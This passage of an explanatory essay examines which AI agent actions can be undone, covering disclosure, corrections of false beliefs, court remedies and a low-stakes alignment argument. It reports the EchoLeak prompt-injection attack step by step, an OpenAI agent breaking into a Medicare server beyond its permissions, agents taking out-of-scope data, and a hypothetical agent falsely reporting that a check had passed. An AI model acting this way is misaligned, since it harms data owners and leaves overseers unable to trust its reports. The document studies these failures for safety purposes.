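where $k$ is the average cost of delaying one action. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a mistake, the check catches 60 per cent of them, and each would have cost £100. The hold is worth 6p per message. A weekly offer can wait ten minutes for less than that, but a login code that arrives ten minutes late is probably useless. If nobody checks anything during the hold, $q$ is zero and the shop has merely slowed itself down.

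Delay can also cause harm directly. If an agent discovers that someone has stolen an access token, a one-hour hold on its request to cancel the token gives the thief another hour to use it. A correction may wait in the same queue as other messages while customers act on the original mistake. Soft deletion has a similar drawback, since a customer's data can still be stolen for 48 hours after the customer asks the company to erase it.

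Abdelwahab says Railway's approach is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. This works well for deleting a database, which is seldom urgent, but less well when an action is both urgent and irreversible. If the coffee shop learns that one of its machines can catch fire, it can't unsend a warning to the owners, but holding the warning for two hours could be worse than sending one that turns out to be wrong.

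## Can disclosed information be taken back?

Delaying an agent's message gives people time to stop it before it goes out. Once someone has learned something new from the message, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure, because the principal doesn't control that person's memory or copies. The principal may still be able to make the information useless, or persuade a court to limit what people do with it.

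### Why disclosure has no inverse

If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, someone can move it back. But if it sends the file to the wrong person, the original stays where it was, and reversing the mistake would mean deleting the recipient's copy and undoing whatever they learned from reading it.

Disclosure can't be reversed even in principle. The principal can ask a stranger to delete a file but can't delete it from the stranger's laptop, and nobody can make the stranger forget it. The coffee shop would also have to ask its customers to return its machines, but a customer who returns a machine no longer has it, whereas someone who returns a document may have kept a copy.

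The principal also can't check that a recipient has deleted the information, because no demonstration can prove that someone doesn't still have a copy. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, paid hackers who had stolen data about pupils and teachers in December 2024, and received a video that appeared to show them deleting it. In May 2025 somebody used the data to demand money from school districts.

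Each extra recipient makes complete deletion less likely. If an agent emails a spreadsheet to 20 people and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of deleting every copy they hold, the chance that no copy survives is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

The principal may escape harm because people forget most of what they read and some thieves never open the files they steal, but the principal can't make either happen or find out whether it has. Inside a single company, an administrator can sometimes delete an unopened email from every inbox, which prevents a disclosure rather than undoing one. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may record an earlier state in full without giving anyone the power to restore it. After a disclosure, such a log is still useful for finding out who received what.

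### Passwords, plans and medical records

The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it. Suppose the coffee shop's agent pastes the password for the order system into a question on a public support forum, and an employee changes the password ten minutes later. Everyone who read the post still knows the old password, but it no longer works. The shop has prevented the harm without reversing the disclosure, provided nobody used the password in those ten minutes. An intruder who used it in that time could have copied the customer list or created their own account, and changing the password would fix neither.

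Many owners leave leaked passwords and access keys unchanged. GitGuardian, a company that searches software code for them, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that 70 per cent of the valid ones it had detected in public code in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but anyone who finds a key can easily test whether it works.

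A leaked plan or price loses its value with time. Suppose a shop intends to announce a sale on Friday and its agent tells a competitor on Monday. If the leak costs the shop £200 in lost sales each day until the announcement, the total is £800, whereas a leak on Thursday would cost £200. The shop can limit the loss by announcing the sale on Tuesday or by replacing the plan. Other commercial secrets, such as a recipe or a manufacturing method, can stay valuable for decades.

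A medical record stays sensitive after it leaks, and its owner can't replace it like a bank card. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several large Australian data breaches, which exposed both replaceable and irreplaceable information. Origin Energy's breach exposed card and bank details, which banks can replace, for around 900,000 people. The breach at Optus, a mobile phone company, affected 9.5 million customers and included passport numbers and home addresses. A government can issue a new passport, but few people will move house because of a leak. Medibank, a health insurer, lost control of personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people.

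Most protection for such records therefore has to come before any disclosure. In December 2025, hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents in Manage My Health, a New Zealand website where patients can see their records. Many of the patients had not known they had an account. According to Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach*, the country's Privacy Commissioner recommended deleting the details in accounts that patients still had not activated after three months. Deleting those details would also prevent an AI agent from later leaking them.

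### What courts and regulators can restore

Courts can order people to return documents and delete data, which changes what those people may do with the information. Such orders are often worth having, but they don't reverse the disclosure, because people still know what they learned.

One remedy is an injunction, a court order that can forbid someone to publish information they received in confidence. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, described its work in his memoir *Spycatcher*. In 1986 the British government obtained temporary injunctions that stopped two newspapers from reporting his allegations. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and travellers could bring copies home to Britain. In October 1988, in *Attorney-General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)*, the House of Lords (then the UK's highest court) refused to make the injunctions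 permanent, reasoning that worldwide publication had already destroyed the secrecy they were meant to protect.

The judges did make the *Sunday Times* give up the profits from an extract it had printed just before the American publication. This was compensation, but people who had read the extract still knew what it said.

An injunction can prevent further harm after a secret is out, though it can't restore the privacy already lost. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept in place an order that stopped an English newspaper from publishing a story about a celebrity's sex life, although foreign publications and many websites had already named him. The majority held that privacy protects people from intrusion as well as from the loss of a secret, and that newspaper coverage would cause him and his children further distress. The same reasoning could apply to a medical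 record that an agent has posted online.

Courts can also limit the head start a competitor gains from confidential information. Under the springboard doctrine, as it is known in English law, a judge may bar the competitor from using that advantage for roughly as long as it would have taken to get there honestly. If a stolen design would have taken six months to develop, a six-month ban can restore much of the owner's commercial position, although the competitor still knows the design when the ban ends.

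American courts have a detailed procedure for privileged documents, which are confidential communications between lawyers and their clients that opponents normally may not see. An agent sorting thousands of files for a lawsuit could easily hand one over by mistake. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B), the sender notifies the recipient, who must then:

1. Promptly return, set aside or destroy the document and any copies.
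2. Not use or disclose the information until the court has settled the claim of privilege.
3. Take reasonable steps to retrieve the document from anyone who has already received it.

A separate rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), preserves the privilege if the disclosure was accidental and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Together the rules can completely restore the document's legal status, so the opponent can't present it at trial. But a lawyer who has read that the other side fears a certain witness may find it hard to ignore that when preparing her case.

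In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), California's Supreme Court upheld a more drastic solution, an order removing the claimants' lawyers and expert witnesses from the case. One of the lawyers had received an opponent's confidential notes, apparently by accident, and used them with the experts. The claimants could continue with new lawyers and experts who had never seen the notes. This is as close as a court can get to undoing what people have learned, but it works only because lawyers and experts can be replaced, so it can't help a customer whose neighbours have read her medical record.

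The right to erasure in Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data on certain grounds, for example because it no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing it that the person wants links and copies deleted. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, and the regulation doesn't cover what individuals do in their purely personal lives.

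Erasure restores some control over future use. If the coffee shop's agent sends a customer's address to a courier company by mistake, the customer can avoid the company's advertising by having it delete the address. If the agent sends the address to her former husband, Article 17 probably gives her little help, and in any case she would have to rely on him to be honest about deleting it.

### Removing data from a trained model

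An organisation can delete a customer from a database by removing her row, but a trained language model has no such row. During training, each document slightly changes many of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The effects of one person's record overlap with those of everything else in the training data.

Developers can remove the record's influence completely by training a new model without it, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Machine unlearning takes less, because it adjusts the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted information. Developers try to keep these changes small to preserve the model's other abilities, so much of the information can remain in the weights.

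*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that quantizing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning had appeared to remove. Quantization is a common way to shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. If the smaller version stores only one decimal place, both numbers become 0.3, and the change disappears. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge that the researchers had tried to remove. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent.

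The researchers used fairly small models and proposed a method that resists the problem better, so the figures don't set a limit on what unlearning can achieve. They show that a deletion is hard to verify, because a model that passes a test in one form may fail it in another. Even a perfect method wouldn't change copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

### Disclosure through reading tools

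An agent can disclose information without sending a message or changing a record. When it searches the web or opens a page, it sends a request that somebody outside receives.

Suppose the coffee shop finds a dangerous fault in one of its machines and asks its agent to prepare a recall in confidence. The agent searches for the machine's model number with "boiler fault", then for the rules on product recalls, then for the price of replacing 400 units. Each search looks ordinary, but the search company could infer the recall from the three together before customers hear of it. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies this problem in agents that combine web research with a company's private documents. It distinguishes three things an observer might infer from the searches: which questions the agent is researching, the answers to questions about the private documents, and other facts about those documents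 that nobody had asked about.

An agent's choice of pages can also reveal private information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines the program code and recorded behaviour of four agents, including OpenAI's Codex. All four repeatedly read something, reasoned about it and chose the next search or page. Private material influenced each choice, so someone who could see the requests could infer parts of that material. An observer who followed an agent for long enough might also build a profile of its user's interests.

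A web address can carry data out directly. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Aim named the attack EchoLeak. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks the assistant a question, and it retrieves the email along with other documents.
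3. Following the instructions, the assistant writes a link to an image on the web and puts private data into the address.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Nobody had to click on anything or approve a message. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

Logs are easier to overlook. Many companies send a record of everything their agents do to an outside service that helps find faults. If the coffee shop's agent opens a customer's file to check a delivery date, the log may copy her name, address and order history to that service. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of an agent's work, and that checking only the final answer is therefore not enough.

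Marking a tool "read-only" means that it doesn't change data, but it may still disclose private data. The survey recommends information-flow control, in which a program labels private data and tracks where it goes. Before each request, the program checks whether the destination may receive data with that label. The survey found no other mechanism that addresses both leaks assembled from several harmless-looking pieces and inferences drawn over a whole session.

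Language models make the tracking difficult because they can rephrase private information beyond recognition. A cautious program therefore has to treat everything the agent writes after opening a private document as private. That would stop the recall searches, but also most useful research on the recall. The shop could reduce the problem by having the agent search the web before it opens any private files, but the agent may not know what to search for until it has read them.

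### How often do agents take more than they need?

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) measures acquisition and disclosure separately in ten agents. Acquisition means that the agent reads data outside the scope of its task. To test disclosure, the researchers probed the agent after the task to see whether it would reveal such data.

| Measure | Lowest of the ten agents | Highest of the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
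| Acquired out-of-scope data during the task | 6.77% | 51.95% |
| Disclosed out-of-scope data when probed afterwards | 16.67% | 57.53% |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, had the lowest acquisition rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest. Agents that completed more of their tasks generally acquired more data they didn't need. The rank correlation between task completion and acquisition was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents in the same order. This is partly because an agent that refuses a task or gives up early doesn't read much. When the researchers counted only completed tasks, every agent's acquisition rate went up.

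For every agent, the disclosure rate was higher than the acquisition rate. The disclosure rate includes cases where the agent acquired no out-of-scope data during the task, so it doesn't measure the share of acquired data that leaks. The figures also need caution when applied to a real company, because the probe was a deliberate test and all the agents are older or weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The correlation gives little reason to expect more capable agents to be more discreet by default.

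Acquisition matters for reversibility because the shop may still be able to undo it. If the shop runs the model on its own computers, unneeded data in the agent's context hasn't reached an outsider, and the shop can delete it until a search or message sends it out. If another company runs the model, that company receives the data as soon as the agent reads it, and the shop depends on that company's promises about storage and deletion.

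### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files without permission from an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, announcing the incident, said the site held non-sensitive statistics. He said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, although investigations were continuing.

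OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

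| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a security flaw |
| 24 September | Albanese's announcement reaches the Australian public |

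OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to tell the government, which it did by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learnt to inform people "even with partial information". In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explains that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

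The effect of the delay depended on what the agent had learned. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The statistics probably do little harm, whoever has them. The government can make the file names, the settings and the way in largely useless by repairing or replacing the site, much as changing a password makes the old one useless. But it couldn't start until it knew about the flaw, which anyone else could have found and used during those twelve weeks. The responsible minister has since asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

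If the agent had opened patient records, prompt notice would have let the government fix the flaw and warn the patients, but the records would have remained just as sensitive. OpenAI could have deleted its copies, but the government would have had to trust that it had done so. The government also had to rely at first on OpenAI's own review for the statement that there was no evidence of access to such records.

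Even finding out what agents have disclosed is expensive. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November 2026 the Australian government accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents. A reporting duty could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the eight weeks before the discovery, when OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report.

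## Can changes to other people's beliefs and plans be undone?

A false statement seems easier to take back than a leaked secret, because the agent's principal can tell people it was wrong. But by then they may have acted on the statement, and others may have responded to those actions.

Taking back a false statement involves three tasks: deleting or recalling the message, returning the recipient to what they would have believed without it, and undoing any purchases, promises or sacrifices people made because of it. A principal can do one of these without the others. If the coffee shop deletes a wrong answer from its chat window after a customer has read it, she still believes the answer and has lost the evidence of what the shop told her.

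### From a belief to other people's commitments

Suppose the shop's agent tells a woman opening a café that a £480 machine can make 120 cups an hour, when it can make only 30. She reads this on Monday and buys the machine on Tuesday. On Wednesday she signs a contract to serve coffee at a weekend conference. On Thursday she hires a barista for the weekend, and he turns down a £240 shift elsewhere.

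The shop will refund the machine whenever she asks, but returning it costs £30. If she pulls out of the conference, the organiser has to pay £150 more for another caterer.

| Day the correction arrives | What there is to undo | Cost of undoing it | People affected besides the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A belief | A few minutes | Café owner |
| Tuesday | The belief and a purchase | £30 | Café owner |
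| Wednesday | Also a contract | £180 | Café owner, organiser |
| Thursday | Also the barista's weekend | £420 | Café owner, organiser, barista |

The barista has never heard of the shop, so he won't receive its correction. Paying him £240 would compensate him, but he wouldn't get his shift back if the other employer has already found somebody else.

By Thursday it may be cheaper to make the plans work than to undo them. The café owner could pay £30 to return the machine and £200 to hire a bigger one. That would cost £230 instead of £420, and neither the organiser nor the barista would lose anything.

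### How much of a false belief survives a correction?

Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for people's tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. The researchers gave participants false feedback about their performance on an unfamiliar task, then explained that the feedback had been random. The false feedback continued to affect the participants' views of their own ability. The second experiment found the same effect in observers who had watched the task and heard the explanation. A fuller debriefing, which also described how impressions can persist after their evidence is discredited, generally removed the participants' false views of themselves.

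Thinking up reasons for a false belief may help it survive correction. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to write down why this might be so. The belief could persist after people learned that the cases were fictitious, and thinking up an explanation seemed to be part of the reason. A café owner who has worked out her staffing around 120 cups an hour has also reasoned further from the original claim.

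Researchers have also tested whether people keep using information after it is retracted. In the standard experiment, which Connor Desai describes, participants read about an event such as a warehouse fire. They read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later message withdraws that claim. Researchers then ask questions about the fire and count the answers that still rely on the withdrawn cause. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that people relied on the false cause as often when the correction came immediately as when it came later in the story. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people can keep relying on retracted information even when they remember the retraction well.

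These experiments show that some influence often remains after a correction, but it can be small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average remaining effect of $r = -0.05$, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the influence completely. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had seen the false claim and then its correction would be the more misinformed about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the correction had worked perfectly.

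Corrections vary widely around this average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that they worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the claim repeatedly or from a credible source. The finding about delay is compatible with Johnson and Seifert's result, because Johnson and Seifert compared corrections at two points within one short story, while a business may take days to send a correction.

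Corrections may work less well on commercial claims than they do on average. Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* found that corrections had a moderate effect overall, but a weaker one in marketing and politics than in health, and a weaker one on real misinformation than on claims invented for an experiment. Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work on science misinformation. Butler and colleagues argue that they do, while Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their earlier meta-analysis against this criticism in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

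Courts have a similar problem when jurors hear evidence they are not allowed to use. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies and found that such evidence reliably influenced verdicts, and that a judge's instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the influence. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) describes a study of lawsuits against police over allegedly illegal searches, in which jurors were supposed to ignore what the search had found. They awarded punitive damages in 52 per cent of cases when they knew the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and in more than 65 per cent when it had found nothing or they didn't know the result.

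Some jurors may be unwilling to ignore evidence they still think is true. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which people read a trial transcript containing a wiretap. They tended to vote as if they could use the wiretap when they read that it was inadmissible because it was illegal, but not when they read that it was unreliable. An agent's false statement is more like the unreliable wiretap, so the research on jurors probably overstates how hard it would be to correct. The experiment also suggests that the shop should tell the café owner what was wrong with the figure of 120 cups, and not just ask her to disregard it.

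### Correcting false beliefs that an AI system created

AI systems can create false beliefs in conversation and also correct them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When the model argued for the theory, average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started.

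This is good evidence that a thorough correction can remove a new false belief. But the correction came immediately, the second model could target the right claims, and the participants had been unsure to begin with. A customer who receives a two-line email the following week may not read it, or may react differently if she does.

The correction also left people believing the theories less than they had at the start. That was probably an improvement, because about nine in ten of the theories were false. But the same reaction could lead a café owner to distrust everything the coffee shop says and reject a machine that would suit her.

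Misleading statements can be harder to retract if they are true. When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, sometimes by presenting real facts without their context. Such a message may contain no false sentence to withdraw, so a correction has to supply the missing context.

### How long does AI persuasion last?

A false belief may fade even if nobody corrects it. The best-known early evidence on how long changes in belief last comes from reducing false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent and the effect lasted at least two months, although most still believed the theory, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in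 conspiracy theories*.

Newer studies have found that effects on other kinds of opinion are less lasting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after conversations about British policy, and 2,782 replied. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not their plan for this follow-up.

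Persuasion may fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, about 1 per cent would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and covered different issues.

Results for other beliefs are less certain. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements still detectable after two weeks, but in only about 50 people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events. The evidence of an effect on other conspiracy beliefs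 one to two months later was mixed.

People may act on a persuasive conversation before its effect fades. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to an AI system that encouraged donating gave 21p more on average than those who had a neutral conversation. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the money from the first donations.

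Changing what someone believes may also do little to change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. Supplying information was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but did little to change behaviour. So a shop can't assume that a customer who accepts its correction will cancel her order.

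### Reaching everyone who received the original

A correction can only help people who receive it. If it reaches a share $r$ of the people who were misled and removes a share $c$ of the false belief in each of them, the share left over is

$$1 - rc.$$

Suppose the coffee shop's correction reaches 60 per cent of the people it misled and removes 90 per cent of the false belief among those it reaches. Overall, 46 per cent of the false belief remains. Perfect wording would reduce that to 40 per cent, while reaching 90 per cent of the people with the original wording would reduce it to 19 per cent. The shop can email the same 6,000 customers again, but it has no addresses for people who saw the offer on the bargain-hunting forum.

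Hawaii's emergency management agency had to reach a whole state. On 13 January 2018 it mistakenly warned the public that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. MPR News (2018) gives the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.07 | The agency sends the alert to phones and broadcasters |
| 8.09 | It tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8.20 | It posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
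| 8.24 | The governor shares the correction, having forgotten his Twitter password |
| 8.45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system |

The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes, so nearly all of the 38-minute delay came after that. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony to a Senate committee for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), McGinnis (2018) explained that the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. She said the FCC would recommend sending corrections through the same systems as the original alert. Someone who got the alert on their phone and didn't check social media could have waited the full 38 minutes for the correction. Even then, a phone that had since lost its signal might have missed it.

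The correction to Hawaii's false missile alert let people leave their shelters and stop making decisions based on the alert, but it couldn't undo the 38 minutes they had spent expecting a missile. Researchers at UC Irvine analysed more than a million tweets from thousands of people who probably lived in Hawaii, and found that for many, the anxiety lasted for days after they knew there was no threat. People who tweet may not be typical, but the finding shows that correcting a false belief doesn't always end the distress it caused.

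The alert may also have affected how people respond to later alerts. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged the same day that false alarms can erode public confidence in its warnings. A resident who was certain there had been no missile could still take longer to seek shelter next time.

### What can damages restore?

The law can make whoever is responsible for a false statement pay for losses that others suffer by acting on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this principle to statements made by a chatbot.

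Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. The airline refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt had already taken the flights.

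The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its site. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

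Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the person where they would have been if nobody had made the false statement. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what they had paid and what it thought the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The tribunal's itemised figures actually give a difference of $670.88, so two slips in its addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

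It is less clear whether the award put Moffatt where they would have been without the chatbot's false statement. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. They might have applied for the lower fare beforehand, in which case the award was about right, or they might have stayed at home. The money gave Moffatt roughly the deal the chatbot had described. Like hiring the café owner a bigger machine, it left the plan in place and paid to make it work. Damages for a broken contract usually have the same aim, which is to put someone where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise.

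The payment came 15 months after the flights, and Moffatt had to argue the case without a lawyer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but many customers would have no such record, or would decide that a few hundred dollars wasn't worth pursuing.

*Moffatt* is a limited guide to what other courts will do. In an email to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. People further along the chain may also have a weaker claim. The barista who gave up his shift would probably struggle to meet the first condition, because the coffee shop never told him anything and may have owed him no duty of care.

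### When the supervisor is mistaken

The shop can still discover and correct a customer's false belief, but if the employee who supervises the agent is mistaken, she may see no reason to order a reversal. Replit's agent created this problem when it wrongly told Lemkin that his database could not be restored.

The Hawaii alert shows that correcting a false message can depend on someone other than the sender knowing it is false. The employee who sent the alert thought the attack was real, so he had no reason to cancel it. McGinnis said that the employee was the only one who had misunderstood, and that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

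A supervisor's false belief can also affect many actions at once. Suppose the coffee shop's agent reports that an automatic check has passed all its prices, although the check never ran. The supervisor stops reviewing them, and the agent sets a thousand unchecked prices a day for two weeks. Telling her the truth takes a minute, but somebody then has to review 14,000 prices, and customers have already paid some of them.

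Hackenburg et al. and Costello et al. both warn that persuasive AI could undermine human oversight. Their experiments on members of the public don't measure how easily an agent could mislead its supervisor. She may know the system well and be able to inspect its logs, but she may also depend on the agent's own account of its work and trust it after months of good results.

Some findings are still concerning. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Belief perseverance could add to the problem. If a company finds out that an agent's excellent test results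 were wrong, the agent's supervisor may keep some of the confidence those results gave her.

Shorter reports might help supervisors catch an agent's mistakes, but nobody has tested this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for elite human debaters. When the researchers limited the systems to about the debaters' message length and speed, the systems made roughly 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. They still changed people's minds, but were no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching.

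A second supervisor helps only if she has a separate source of information. If two people check independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a false report, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If they both rely on the agent's summary, the same false sentence can mislead them both, and the chance that both miss it stays close to 20 per cent.

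## Which sense of reversibility do low-stakes arguments need?

A low-stakes argument depends on a limit on unrecovered loss, which is the loss that remains after the best available recovery from a bad decision. None of the three senses of reversibility guarantees such a limit by itself, although "reversed before harm" comes closest. The reason lies in how an AI system's mistakes add up in the argument.

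### Christiano's argument

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the low-stakes argument in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters little, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

An aligned system tries to do what people want. According to the argument, if developers have a good objective, meaning a way of scoring decisions that captures what people want, retraining the system on that objective is enough to make it do nearly as well as an aligned one.

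Developers usually have to worry that a system will behave badly in situations its training didn't cover. In a low-stakes setting they can wait for those situations to occur and train on them. If the coffee shop starts selling tea, its agent may misprice tea for a while, but the developers add those mistakes to the training data and the agent adapts. The shop can afford this if the mispriced tea costs it little.

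The formal version uses three quantities:

- $U_t(y)$ is the expected utility if the system makes decision $y$ at step $t$ and then acts as an aligned system would at every later step.
- $\rho$ is the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two decisions at the same step, so it limits how much one bad decision can cost.
- $k$ is the latency. The developers can train the system on everything up to step $t$ in time for its decision at step $t+k$.

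Regret is how much worse the actual system does than an aligned one. To calculate it, imagine replacing the aligned system's decisions with the actual system's, one at a time. Suppose the coffee shop's agent makes only three decisions:

| Decisions by the actual agent | Decisions by an aligned agent | Expected value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | £1,000 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | £990 |
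| 1 and 2 | 3 | £985 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None | £940 |

The total regret is £60, and the three replacements account for £10, £5 and £45 of it. In general, if $y_t$ is the actual decision and $y^*_t$ is what an aligned system would have decided in the same situation, then

$$\text{total regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t) \right).$$

The intermediate values cancel because $U_t(y_t)$ and $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$ are values of the same course of events, in which the actual system makes the decisions through step $t$ and an aligned system makes the rest. The developers can therefore reduce total regret by training the system to choose well at each step, in whatever situation it has reached.

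Christiano aims to keep the total regret over $T$ decisions within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$, where $O$ means the formula leaves out constant factors. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

### Which steps have a proof?

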